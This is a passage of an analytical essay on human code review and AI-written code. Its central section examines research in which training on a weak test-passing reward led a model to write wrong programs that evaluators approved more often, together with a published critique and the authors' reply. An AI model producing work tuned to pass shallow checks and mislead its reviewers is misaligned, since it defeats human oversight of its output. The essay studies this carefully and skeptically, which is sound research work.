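In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants to review a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. Most had at least three years of professional experience. The change contained two security flaws. It wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

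One group received no special instructions. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. Two more groups learned this too and also received a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 items, and the other's had only the seven that applied to this change.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
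| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Across both flaws, participants' detection rate rose from 12 percent to 54 percent, a factor of about four and a half. The paper's abstract describes an eightfold increase in the probability of detecting a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists made no significant further difference.

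All four groups read the same code, so readability can't explain the gap. One participant without instructions admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", but doubted they would have noticed the logged password anyway. Participants who got the instruction knew what kind of fault to look for, which reviewers often don't. A general request to be careful might help much less with an ordinary bug like the one in the leap-year function.

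Attention doesn't help people who can't recognise the problem. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 146 participants were each given one of two versions of a change to a system that manages employees' holidays. Both versions failed to check user input. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone enters database commands in place of ordinary data. The other accepted negative numbers, which users could exploit.

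In the first review, 52 of 80 participants found the SQL injection flaw, but only 14 of 66 found the problem with negative numbers. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. On the second look, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection flaw and 7 of 52 found the problem with negative numbers. The other 60 participants still missed the vulnerability.

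The researchers attribute the gap to familiarity, since many developers know what SQL injection looks like. Code that pastes a user's text into a database command is a recognizable sign of the bug. But the flaws were in different pieces of code, so one may also have been harder to find for other reasons.

### The order of the files

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied 138 Java projects on GitHub and found that files near the top of a pull request receive more comments. This held after they controlled for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests.

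In an experiment on whether reviewers also miss more bugs in later files, 106 participants were asked to review five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. Some participants saw those two files in swapped positions.

One bug was in a function that calculates discounts. According to its comment, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 receive 10 percent off, but the code checks for `membershipLevel > 2`, which leaves out level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61 percent) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when it came last. The paper reports this as 64 percent lower odds, which corresponds to a drop of 25 percentage points.

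The other bug was a missing `break`, a command that stops the computer from running into the next case. When its file came first, 26 of 50 participants found the bug, compared with 24 of 56 when it came last. This difference could be due to chance.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. About three quarters of them thought the position of the bugs had not affected their results. Reviewers may therefore be poor judges of why they miss bugs, which is a reason for caution about the practitioners' explanations described earlier.

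### Mixed changes and large ones

Developers often complain about pull requests that combine unrelated changes. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether splitting them helps. They planted three bugs and asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a Java arcade game. The changes added behaviour for one of the enemies and reorganised some existing code. Half the participants received the changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two.

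The group with the mixed change found 20 of a possible 42 bugs, and the group with the split change found 17. The difference was not significant, and both groups took about the same time. Splitting reduced false alarms from six to one. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on bug detection. It also tested only the effect of mixing, because both groups had the same amount of code to read.

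Di Biase and colleagues cite a finding by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli that people reviewed small changes significantly better than longer, more complex ones. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of complexity.

### Security flaws missed in Chromium OS

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. In a case-control design, they compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security flaw with 374 in which they missed one, looking for differences that might explain the outcomes.

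They then built a statistical model to predict which reviews would catch the flaw. The table shows how much some of the factors improved the model's fit, as a percentage of its initial error.

| Factor | Improvement in fit | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directories (folders) changed | 16.2% | Fewer flaws caught |
| Reviewer's total number of past reviews | 8.6% | Fewer flaws caught |
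| Reviewer's share of past reviews of the file | 7.1% | More flaws caught |
| Whether the change fixes a bug | 5.5% | More flaws caught in bug fixes |
| Time the review took | 2.0% | More flaws caught |
| Cyclomatic complexity of the file | 1.0% | More flaws caught |

The number of directories partly measures size, since it was closely correlated with the number of files and changed lines. Paul and colleagues suggest people who review a lot of code may become tired or hurried. They also think reviewers are more cautious with bug fixes, where the odds of catching a flaw were 4.55 times as high.

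These results may overstate how much more size matters than form. The researchers added the factors one at a time, with directories first and complexity ninth, so complexity got credit only for what the earlier factors hadn't explained. They also measured the complexity of whole files, not of the lines under review, and cyclomatic complexity is a poor guide to how hard people find code to read.

Reviewers also caught some kinds of flaws far more often than others. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, but only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly. People can often recognise a dangerous function from a few lines, while finding an input-checking failure may require running the code. A factor could therefore seem to affect whether reviewers catch flaws only because it is more common in changes whose flaws are hard to see.

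### Reviewing twice as many changes

AI tools can add to reviewers' workload even when each change is easy to read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

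The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Changes labelled as AI-written were larger, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41 for the rest.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses many defects. Automated reviewers also covered about 84 percent of pull requests by the end and may have caught some bugs that people missed.

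### Believing that an AI wrote the code

Reviewers may also change how they read when they think an AI wrote the code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the original code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt supposedly given to it. Other participants saw the same sections without a label.

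An eye tracker recorded how long people's eyes rested on each section and how far they jumped between rests. Short jumps suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming. People looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. They spent an extra 15 seconds on a 25-line section, an increase of 60 percent, and about 5 extra seconds on a complicated six-line section, an increase of a third. The label made little difference for code that was quick to review.

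The length of the jumps did not change, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. They treat short jumps as a sign of thoroughness, but someone who rereads lines may be checking them more carefully without making shorter jumps. Some of the extra time may also have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 participants said they used.

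The experiment did not measure bug detection, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped anyone find a bug. The researchers planted faults to make the reviews realistic, but told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

Twelve participants also said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. A reviewer in the first group could spend longer on AI-written code and still be less likely to notice a logical error.

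Khojah and colleagues also describe two earlier eye-tracking studies. Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had produced a change. Tang and colleagues found that developers who knew they were checking AI-generated code searched more and switched more often between code and comments.

### How people review agents' code in practice

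GitHub records show that people respond differently to code from AI agents, but they don't show whether people miss more bugs in it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. They counted silent approvals as no review, so people may have looked at some of the pull requests in that 61 percent.

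In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the humans'. But about 26 percent of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2 percent of their comments on humans' pull requests. Counting comments can therefore overstate how much people evaluate agents' code.

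*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared comments from human and AI reviewers in 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of code. On agent-written code, about 95 percent of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with 32 percent of the human reviewers' comments.

Human reviewers' conversations about agent-written code were 11.8 percent longer than those about human-written code, but 17 percent began with a question meant to help the reviewer understand the code, compared with 31 percent for human-written code. The agents' code may have been easier to understand, or reviewers may not have expected a useful answer. A longer conversation doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer checked the code carefully. In one, a reviewer spent many turns on an agent that had offered to open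 a pull request and then couldn't.

### Comparing attention with form

Only experiments that count the bugs people find allow a direct comparison with the effects of the code's form. Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment on names and structure is the closest to this kind of experiment.

| Change | Bugs found before | Bugs found after |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for security problems (logged password) | 3% | 46% |
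| Ask for security problems (MD5) | 21% | 61% |
| Move file from last to first (discount bug) | 36% | 61% |
| Move file from last to first (missing `break`) | 43% | 52% |
| Split a mixed change | 48% | 40% |
| Replace misleading names and comments | 65% | 76% |
| Replace poor structure and formatting | 55% | 76% |
| Replace both | 44% | 76% |

The largest difference for form was 32 percentage points (with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 63), compared with 25 points (6 to 43) for moving the discount bug in the file order and 40 points (19 to 60) for the instruction about MD5. The estimate for form is much less certain than the other two, and the intervals overlap so much that these experiments can't show which of the three matters most.

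The tasks also differed. Few people in the security experiment noticed either flaw without instructions, which left plenty of room for improvement. The students in Fakhoury and colleagues' study knew they were looking for a bug, so they were focused on the task whichever version they read. Poor readability might do more harm when reviewers are tired or expect the code to be correct, or it might matter less because they would miss the bug in any version.

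There is good evidence that reviewers' attention and expectations affect whether they catch bugs, even when the code stays the same, but it doesn't establish that these factors matter more than readability.

### Hard code uses up attention

Code that is hard to read leaves reviewers less time and concentration for everything else. Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes for five files and needs about five minutes to check each one properly. If the first two files are convoluted and take ten minutes each, only ten minutes remain for the other three. The reviewer might then miss a bug in the last file, even if that file is clear. An experiment that gives people one file at a time would not detect this effect.

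Reviewers may also miss bugs because of limited working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which people with greater working memory were better at finding delocalised bugs, which span several places in the code. Working memory was only weakly related to finding other kinds of bugs. Code that makes readers keep track of many flags or conditions could therefore interfere most with finding delocalised bugs.

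Poorly written code can also make reviewers more careful. One participant in Khojah and colleagues' study said that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason, but that the same code from an AI immediately looks suspicious. Reviewers who know that an AI wrote a piece of convoluted code might therefore look at it more closely, although those with many other changes waiting may not have time.

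## Does training on evaluators' approval produce unreadable wrong code?

If hard-to-read code uses up reviewers' attention, a training method that made models write such code would weaken review. The main evidence that training can do this is a programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, posted in September 2024 and published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. After training, evaluators approved the model's wrong programs more often, and the programs were less readable. The experiment does not establish whether evaluators approved more of them because they were harder to read.

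### A reward for passing two simple tests

Wen and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is small and old by current standards. They took programming problems from APPS, a collection in which each problem has a description, a reference solution and a set of tests, about 34 on average. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

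They first trained the model to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems, which gave them the "initial model". Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems. The model writes a program, receives a reward of 1 or 0, and becomes more likely to write programs like those that earned a 1.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a second model to predict them, which is the usual source of the reward in RLHF. They instead rewarded programs for passing a problem's two simplest tests, the proxy described earlier, because evaluators in their pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. They considered a test simpler if more of the initial model's programs passed it.

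They checked this proxy by comparing its verdicts with their evaluators' verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Verdicts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One evaluator and another | 0.63 |
| Two-test reward and evaluators | 0.59 |
| Full set of tests and evaluators | 0.49 |

The reward therefore matched a person's verdict almost as well as a second person's verdict did, and better than the full tests did. But the reward and a person can accept the same programs for different reasons. A person may reject a program because they can't follow it, whereas this reward depended only on the program's output, so the one-line and nested versions of the faulty leap-year function would always earn the same reward.

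The experiment provides only limited evidence about training on approval, because the training did not use people's approval of programs. The reward also did not directly favour code that is hard to read. If the model's programs became less readable, that was a side effect of learning to pass simple tests or of some other part of the set-up.

### What the evaluators approved

Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and had each practise on ten programs. They dropped those who cheated, for example by submitting answers that looked like ChatGPT's, and those who tested carelessly. The ten who remained had ten minutes to judge each program. They could run it and write their own tests, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot. They didn't know which model had written a program, and nobody judged the same problem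 twice.

Evaluators rated their confidence that a program was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and any rating above 50 counted as approval. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. A verdict given with 75 percent confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong. Under these rules, evaluators maximise their expected pay by claiming certainty whenever they have more than a one in six chance of being right. The ratings are therefore a poor measure of how sure people were, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The same rules applied to both models, so they don't favour either one.

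| Measure | Initial model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 s | 558 s |

Training raised the approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many programs were correct. Evaluators judged the trained model's programs only slightly more accurately than the 50% expected from guessing.

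They weren't being lazier. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

Harder problems can't explain the rise in false approvals either, because Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on problems that both models got wrong. Their sample contained roughly 100 such problems. If each program received one verdict, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 18-point rise is roughly 5 to 32 points.

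The result is also uncertain because there were only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors on the trained model's programs. A test on the ten pairs of error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A simpler test that ignores the size of each change gives slightly stronger evidence. If training made no difference, the error rates of at least nine of ten people would change in the same direction about 2 percent of the time. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and ten students can't represent reviewers in general.

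### Two wrong programs for one problem

One pair of programs in the paper shows what evaluators faced. Each program receives a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and a series of queries, each consisting of a start and an end position. For each query, the program must output 1 if the whole list can be rearranged so that the numbers from start to end add up to zero, and 0 otherwise.

A correct program has to check only that the range covers an even number of positions and that the list contains enough 1s to fill half of them and enough −1s to fill the other half.

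Both models got this wrong. Here is the core of the initial model's program, condensed and with clearer variable names.

```python
a.sort()

def check(start, end):
    return 1 if a[start - 1] + a[end - 1] == 0 else 0
```

The program sorts the list and then adds only the two numbers at the ends of the range. For the list −1, 1, 1 and a query from position 1 to 3, the two end numbers cancel, so the program outputs 1. But three numbers that are each 1 or −1 cannot add up to zero, so the right answer is 0. A reader of `check` can see that it uses two numbers when the problem is about the whole range.

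The trained model's program works differently. This version is also condensed, with clearer names.

```python
queries.sort(key=lambda q: q[1])
total = 0
for i in range(n):
    total += a[i]
    while queries and queries[0][1] <= i:
        start, end, number = queries.pop(0)
        answers.append(1 if total - a[start - 1] == 0 else 0)
while queries:
    queries.pop(0)
    answers.append(0)
```

It sorts the queries by their end positions, keeps a running total of the list, and answers queries as it passes their ends. It has at least four mistakes:

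- It never considers rearranging the list.
- It subtracts one number from the running total, although everything before the range should come off.
- It gives the answers in sorted order instead of the order of the queries.
- It answers 0 to every query that ends at the last position, because `i` stops one short of it.

None of these is obvious at a glance. The original program is harder to read than this condensed version because it has one-letter names and a counter it updates but never uses. It passed 26.8 percent of the full tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the initial model's program.

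According to Wen and colleagues, evaluators easily located the error in `check`. With the trained model's program, they put more effort into writing tests, and the program passed all of them. A test as small as the list −1, 1 with a query from position 1 to 2 could have exposed the program's error, because the correct answer is 1 and the program gives 0.

This explanation is plausible, but the pair can't confirm it because the two programs contain different bugs. Evaluators may have caught the error in `check` because the function was short and clear, or because their tests happened to trigger that error and not the others. The pair also comes from a handful of examples that Wen and colleagues chose to illustrate their findings.

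### Passing the evaluators' tests

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations of their verdicts to find out how the trained model's programs had misled them. The most direct explanation is that some wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, though none of those tests had been part of the training. The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

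The trained model's programs weren't always further from correct than the initial model's. Of four examples for which the paper gives pass rates, the trained model's program did worse on the full tests in two and better in the other two. In one where it did better, the program passed four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was completely confident that it was correct. It passed only 26.8 percent of the full tests, but the initial model's program passed none.

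This change follows closely from the reward, because evaluators write simple tests and training favoured programs that pass them. The change could raise the false approval rate even if programs stayed as readable as before.

### Fewer helper functions and more complex control flow

Wen and colleagues also measured cyclomatic complexity and counted helper functions, small functions such as `check` that each do one part of a program's job. The trained model's wrong programs had higher complexity and fewer helper functions than the initial model's. But cyclomatic complexity, as noted earlier, is a weak guide to how hard people find code to check.

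The two findings may also overlap. If the tool averaged complexity over a program's functions, fewer helper functions would raise the average even if the total number of decisions stayed the same.

The evaluators' accounts give some support to the readability explanation. In another example, the initial model's program did not handle one of the problem's conditions, but its structure was clear enough for evaluators to notice this without running any tests. The trained model's program for the same problem had complicated control flow that they struggled to understand, so they wrote three tests, and it passed them all. On the full test suite, it passed 32.6 percent of the tests, compared with 58.1 percent for the initial model's program.

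### Fewer obvious mistakes

Evaluators often began by scanning for a line that would fail in an unusual case, such as one that reads past the end of a list. The trained model's programs contained fewer of these lines, so evaluators found fewer bugs this way.

One problem in the paper is to determine whether a ticket clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in a line the right change. Tickets cost 25 rubles, and each person has a single 25-, 50- or 100-ruble note. The initial model's program checked the notes of the one or two people just ahead of each customer, but didn't handle the front of the line, where nobody is ahead. Evaluators spotted this quickly. Wen and colleagues describe it as an error that would crash the program. But in Python, position −1 in a list means the last item, so the program would give the first customer change from the last customer's money.

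The trained model's program avoided this mistake but was still wrong. Evaluators wrote five tests for it, and it passed them all.

This explanation describes code that is almost the opposite of unreadable. A program with fewer visible faults looks more professional, and people who worry about polished AI code would expect that to make reviewers less careful.

Avoiding such mistakes can also raise code's complexity score. To handle the front of the line safely, a program has to check that the earlier position exists before using it, and each check adds a decision. The trained model's ticket program contains such checks, so part of the rise in cyclomatic complexity may come from protective conditions rather than from logic that hides a bug. The paper doesn't report how large that part is.

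### Why readability's share of the effect is unknown

An evaluator approves a wrong program when neither reading it nor testing it reveals a bug. If we assume for simplicity that reading and testing succeed or fail independently, the false approval rate is the share of bugs that reading misses multiplied by the share that testing misses. The numbers in this table are invented, but they give false approval rates close to those Wen and colleagues measured.

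| Scenario | Reading misses | Testing misses | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| After, if only testing gets worse | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| After, if only reading gets worse | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| After, if both get worse | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The measured rates aren't enough to distinguish these scenarios. It is unlikely that only reading got worse, because the trained model's wrong programs passed more of the evaluators' tests. But reduced readability could have contributed nothing to the rise or caused a large part of it.

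Reading and testing affect each other, which makes the shares even harder to separate. Someone who sees that `check` adds only two numbers knows to try a range of three, while someone who can't follow the code has to guess which inputs are risky. Poor readability can therefore lead to weak tests, and a passed test can make people stop reading.

Separating the two would take an experiment that varies only the form of the code, like the one suggested earlier for the leap-year function. A researcher could write a clearer version of each of the trained model's wrong programs, with the same output for every input, and compare how often evaluators approve the two versions. Repeating the comparison without letting evaluators run the code would isolate the effect of reading it. Wen and colleagues observed that readability fell, but they ran neither comparison.

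### Training on all the tests

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that earned a reward only if its program passed every APPS test for the problem, then had people judge its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose this time. The false approval rate increased much less than with the two-test reward, and evaluators' confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

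Reinforcement learning on code therefore doesn't have to make wrong programs more convincing. The weak reward seems to cause this effect, which fits the explanation based on test-passing. A program that handles only simple cases can pass the two tests used for the reward, but it will usually fail some of the other 32 or so.

The result doesn't rule out readability as a cause. Wen and colleagues report helper functions and complexity for the initial model and the model trained on two tests, but not for this one. If its wrong programs were as complex as those from the model trained on two tests, and people still caught the bugs, complexity would look unimportant. If they were as clear as the initial model's, readability would remain a possible cause. Checking this would take little work, because the programs exist or could be generated again.

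### The critique of December 2025

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind that paper's experiments. They had planned to build on the work but became suspicious when their own trained models gave the same answer, A or B, to about 98 percent of questions. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but argue that flaws in the set-up make these experiments a poor guide to how much this happens in standard RLHF.

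Most of the critique concerns the other half of the paper, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. There, the false approval rate rose by 24 points. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The automatic judge that supplied the reward had no access to the story. Under these conditions, the model could learn to make its answers sound right, but not to answer correctly.

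They reran one version of this experiment with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, but had stayed at about 50 percent in the original experiment. They then cut the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. That pattern may depend on the older model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

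In the programming experiment, they found that the software cut off any problem description longer than 384 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They added a marker to the end of each description to see how often this happened. The marker was missing in roughly 30 percent of cases by one figure in the critique and 35 percent by another. The software also limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, perhaps 30 or 40 short lines of Python.

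Each limit could have made the programs harder to read for reasons unrelated to winning evaluators' approval. A program that runs past the output limit loses its ending and probably fails the tests, so training would favour compact programs with fewer helper functions, which take up extra lines. A model given only part of the description might also add conditions for cases the missing part could contain, making the program more complicated.

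Chandna and colleagues didn't test these ideas. Their failed replication covered only the questions about stories. For programming, they checked that the initial model's accuracy was about what the paper reported and measured how much text the software cut. They didn't rerun the programming training or any part of the human study. They wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the two limits explained most of the effect in programming.

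The paper's evidence gives some reason to agree. In the example with the list of 1s and −1s, the trained model's program is 24 lines and the initial model's is 16, so a need to save space doesn't explain that case. The version trained on all the tests is more informative. Wen and colleagues probably used the same limits for it. If so, a model under those limits could still learn to write more correct programs while misleading people much less, and the limits alone can't explain the rise in false approvals. They could still explain the missing helper functions, since nobody has reported whether that version's programs had them.

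### The reply and what survives

Wen and colleagues' reply appears with the version of the critique on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research is discussed. They say that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is weak, and that they never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long text, and that companies with less computing power than the largest AI developers may face the same problem. They agree that researchers should study how such details affect the results.

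The defence of the weak reward is convincing for programming. People with ten minutes per program do write only a few simple tests, and the two-test reward openly imitated this. It also avoided the problem with the judge that couldn't see the story, because it ran each program and checked the output. The reply is weaker on the output limit. Others also cut off text, but that doesn't show that the limit left the style of the programs unchanged.

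The human results for programming still hold despite the critique. Ten evaluators who didn't know which model they were judging approved more of the trained model's wrong programs, and the cut-off prompts during training don't change that. But the critique weakens the conclusions that standard RLHF would have an effect of this size and that optimising for approval made the code less readable. The output limit could also have made the code less readable, and nobody has tested that explanation.

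The results also don't show that the model learned to deceive deliberately. Wen and colleagues tried to detect its wrong programs from its internal activity, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had trained to insert flaws on purpose. On this model, the method did little better than guessing. That is consistent with the programs misleading people without the model representing them as wrong, but the method may have failed for technical reasons.

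### Later research on code

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the programming experiment with human evaluators. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, published between July 2021 and October 2026. Only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so a method that helped code pass more tests but made it harder to read would usually go unnoticed.

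Kadam describes two ways training could make code unnecessarily long. Earlier research on RLHF found that gains in reward came largely from longer answers. Other researchers found that GRPO, a widely used method that compares a model's attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, has a bias towards longer answers, especially wrong ones. If this bias carried over to programs, wrong code would become wordier without anyone intending it. But according to Kadam, no one has directly studied how either effect affects code quality, and longer code isn't necessarily harder to read.

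Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, tested whether a reward can protect readability. They trained three small models on 200 Python problems with a reward for passing tests, and trained a second copy of each with an added reward for code quality. Existing code-checking tools supplied this quality score by looking for problems such as high complexity, unused code, poor names, missing documentation and security flaws. Each problem has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the weights, the score is

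quality = 1 / (1 + W)

so code with no problems scores 1, and a single low-severity problem, with a weight of 1, halves the score. Quality counted for half of the total reward, passing tests for 30 percent and correct formatting for the rest.

| Model | Quality score, without → with quality reward | Share of tests passed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
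| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

All three models' quality scores rose, as expected when the score is part of the reward. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness didn't suffer, which is true of the two larger models but not of the smallest. They also showed people pairs of unlabeled programs, one from each of the two Qwen models, and asked which was of higher quality. People chose the program from the model with the quality reward in 78.6 percent of 159 comparisons.

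If training on tests makes code less readable, developers can therefore counter that effect, at least with small models and short problems. People in the experiment who saw both versions preferred the tidier one, so a reward learned from such choices would probably favour good names and simple structure, which the two-test reward ignored. Training on actual human approval could then make wrong code easier to read. Whether reviewers would catch more bugs in such code or trust it too readily is unknown, because Robeyns and Aitchison asked people to judge quality rather than find bugs.

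*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) re-examined two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on whether its programs passed tests and the other on whether a stronger AI model judged them correct. When Fetanat had both versions generate new answers to 421 problems, 63 and 67 percent of their programs were not valid Python, mostly because of a misplaced bracket. Since both versions made these errors, approval training alone does not explain them. The stronger AI model still approved about 61 percent of the invalid programs from the version it had helped to train.

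The damage probably doesn't come from training on approval. The version trained on tests was affected almost as much, and in answers saved from the original study both versions produced invalid code only 0.42 percent of the time, about the same as the untrained model. Fetanat leaves the cause open and doesn't rule out a fault in loading the trained models. The saved answers are more useful evidence here, and they show that training on an AI judge's approval hadn't made the model write more invalid code. They don't show whether its valid programs had become harder for people to read, because Fetanat measured validity, the judge's verdicts and test results, and no person reviewed the code.

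## Is the code of current AI models harder to read than human code?

Studies that compare AI-written code with human code disagree. When AI agents build a program in stages, their code is more repetitive than typical human projects and concentrates more of its complexity in a few large functions. But when a model writes a single short function from a description, the result is usually shorter than a person's version and has fewer branches. A model whose programs become less readable after training, as those of Wen and colleagues' model did in 2024, can still write more readable programs than people do.

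Most of these studies score code with software tools instead of asking people to read it, so they are only indirect evidence of how hard the code is for reviewers to read.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 36 programming problems, which are divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint of each problem, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and has to extend its own code, with no record of the earlier conversation.

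One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python will have a lot to rewrite. The instructions describe only what the program must do, so the agent has to decide how to organise the code, and it never sees the tests.

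Orlanski and colleagues scored the code in two ways. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function first gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Here is an invented program with three functions.

| Function | Cyclomatic complexity | Lines | Mass |
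|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only A is above the limit, so erosion is 72 ÷ 100 = 0.72. If a programmer splits A's 11 decision points among three functions with complexities of 5, 5 and 4, no function exceeds 10 and erosion drops to 0, even though the program makes the same decisions. The score therefore measures how concentrated the complexity is rather than the total amount.

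Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code ÷ all lines

The researchers wrote 137 rules for recognising wasteful patterns. If the rules flag 20 lines of a 100-line program, 30 lines are duplicates, and 10 lines are in both groups, verbosity is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40.

Erosion rose during 77 percent of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The program first used a standard library to read the options a user types, but by the last version it read seven options with its own code, using a nearly identical pair of branches for each.

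### The comparison with 473 human projects

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion, twice the human projects' average of 0.34, and 0.44 for verbosity, 2.3 times the human average of 0.19. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. Small hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones.

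The agents' erosion scores also rose faster, by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with 0.005 from one sampled commit (a saved change) to the next in the typical human project. The two steps aren't equivalent, because a checkpoint always adds new requirements and a commit can be any size.

The comparison of averages has a similar weakness. People maintain the human projects, sometimes with many contributors, whereas the agents worked alone and were told only to write a program that met the requirements. People working alone under those instructions might also write repetitive code, but the comparison includes no human solutions to the same 36 problems.

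It is also unknown whether people find code with high erosion harder to check. Orlanski and colleagues tested whether erosion predicts trouble for the agents, and found almost no correlation (−0.02) between erosion and how many tests an agent passed at the next checkpoint. The program's length was a better predictor, at −0.21. Higher erosion was also associated with slightly higher costs at the next checkpoint, but length predicted those better too.

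### Differences between models and the effect of prompts

The results vary widely around the average. In the table, a checkpoint counts as passed only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make the program fail every later checkpoint.

| Code written by | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% |
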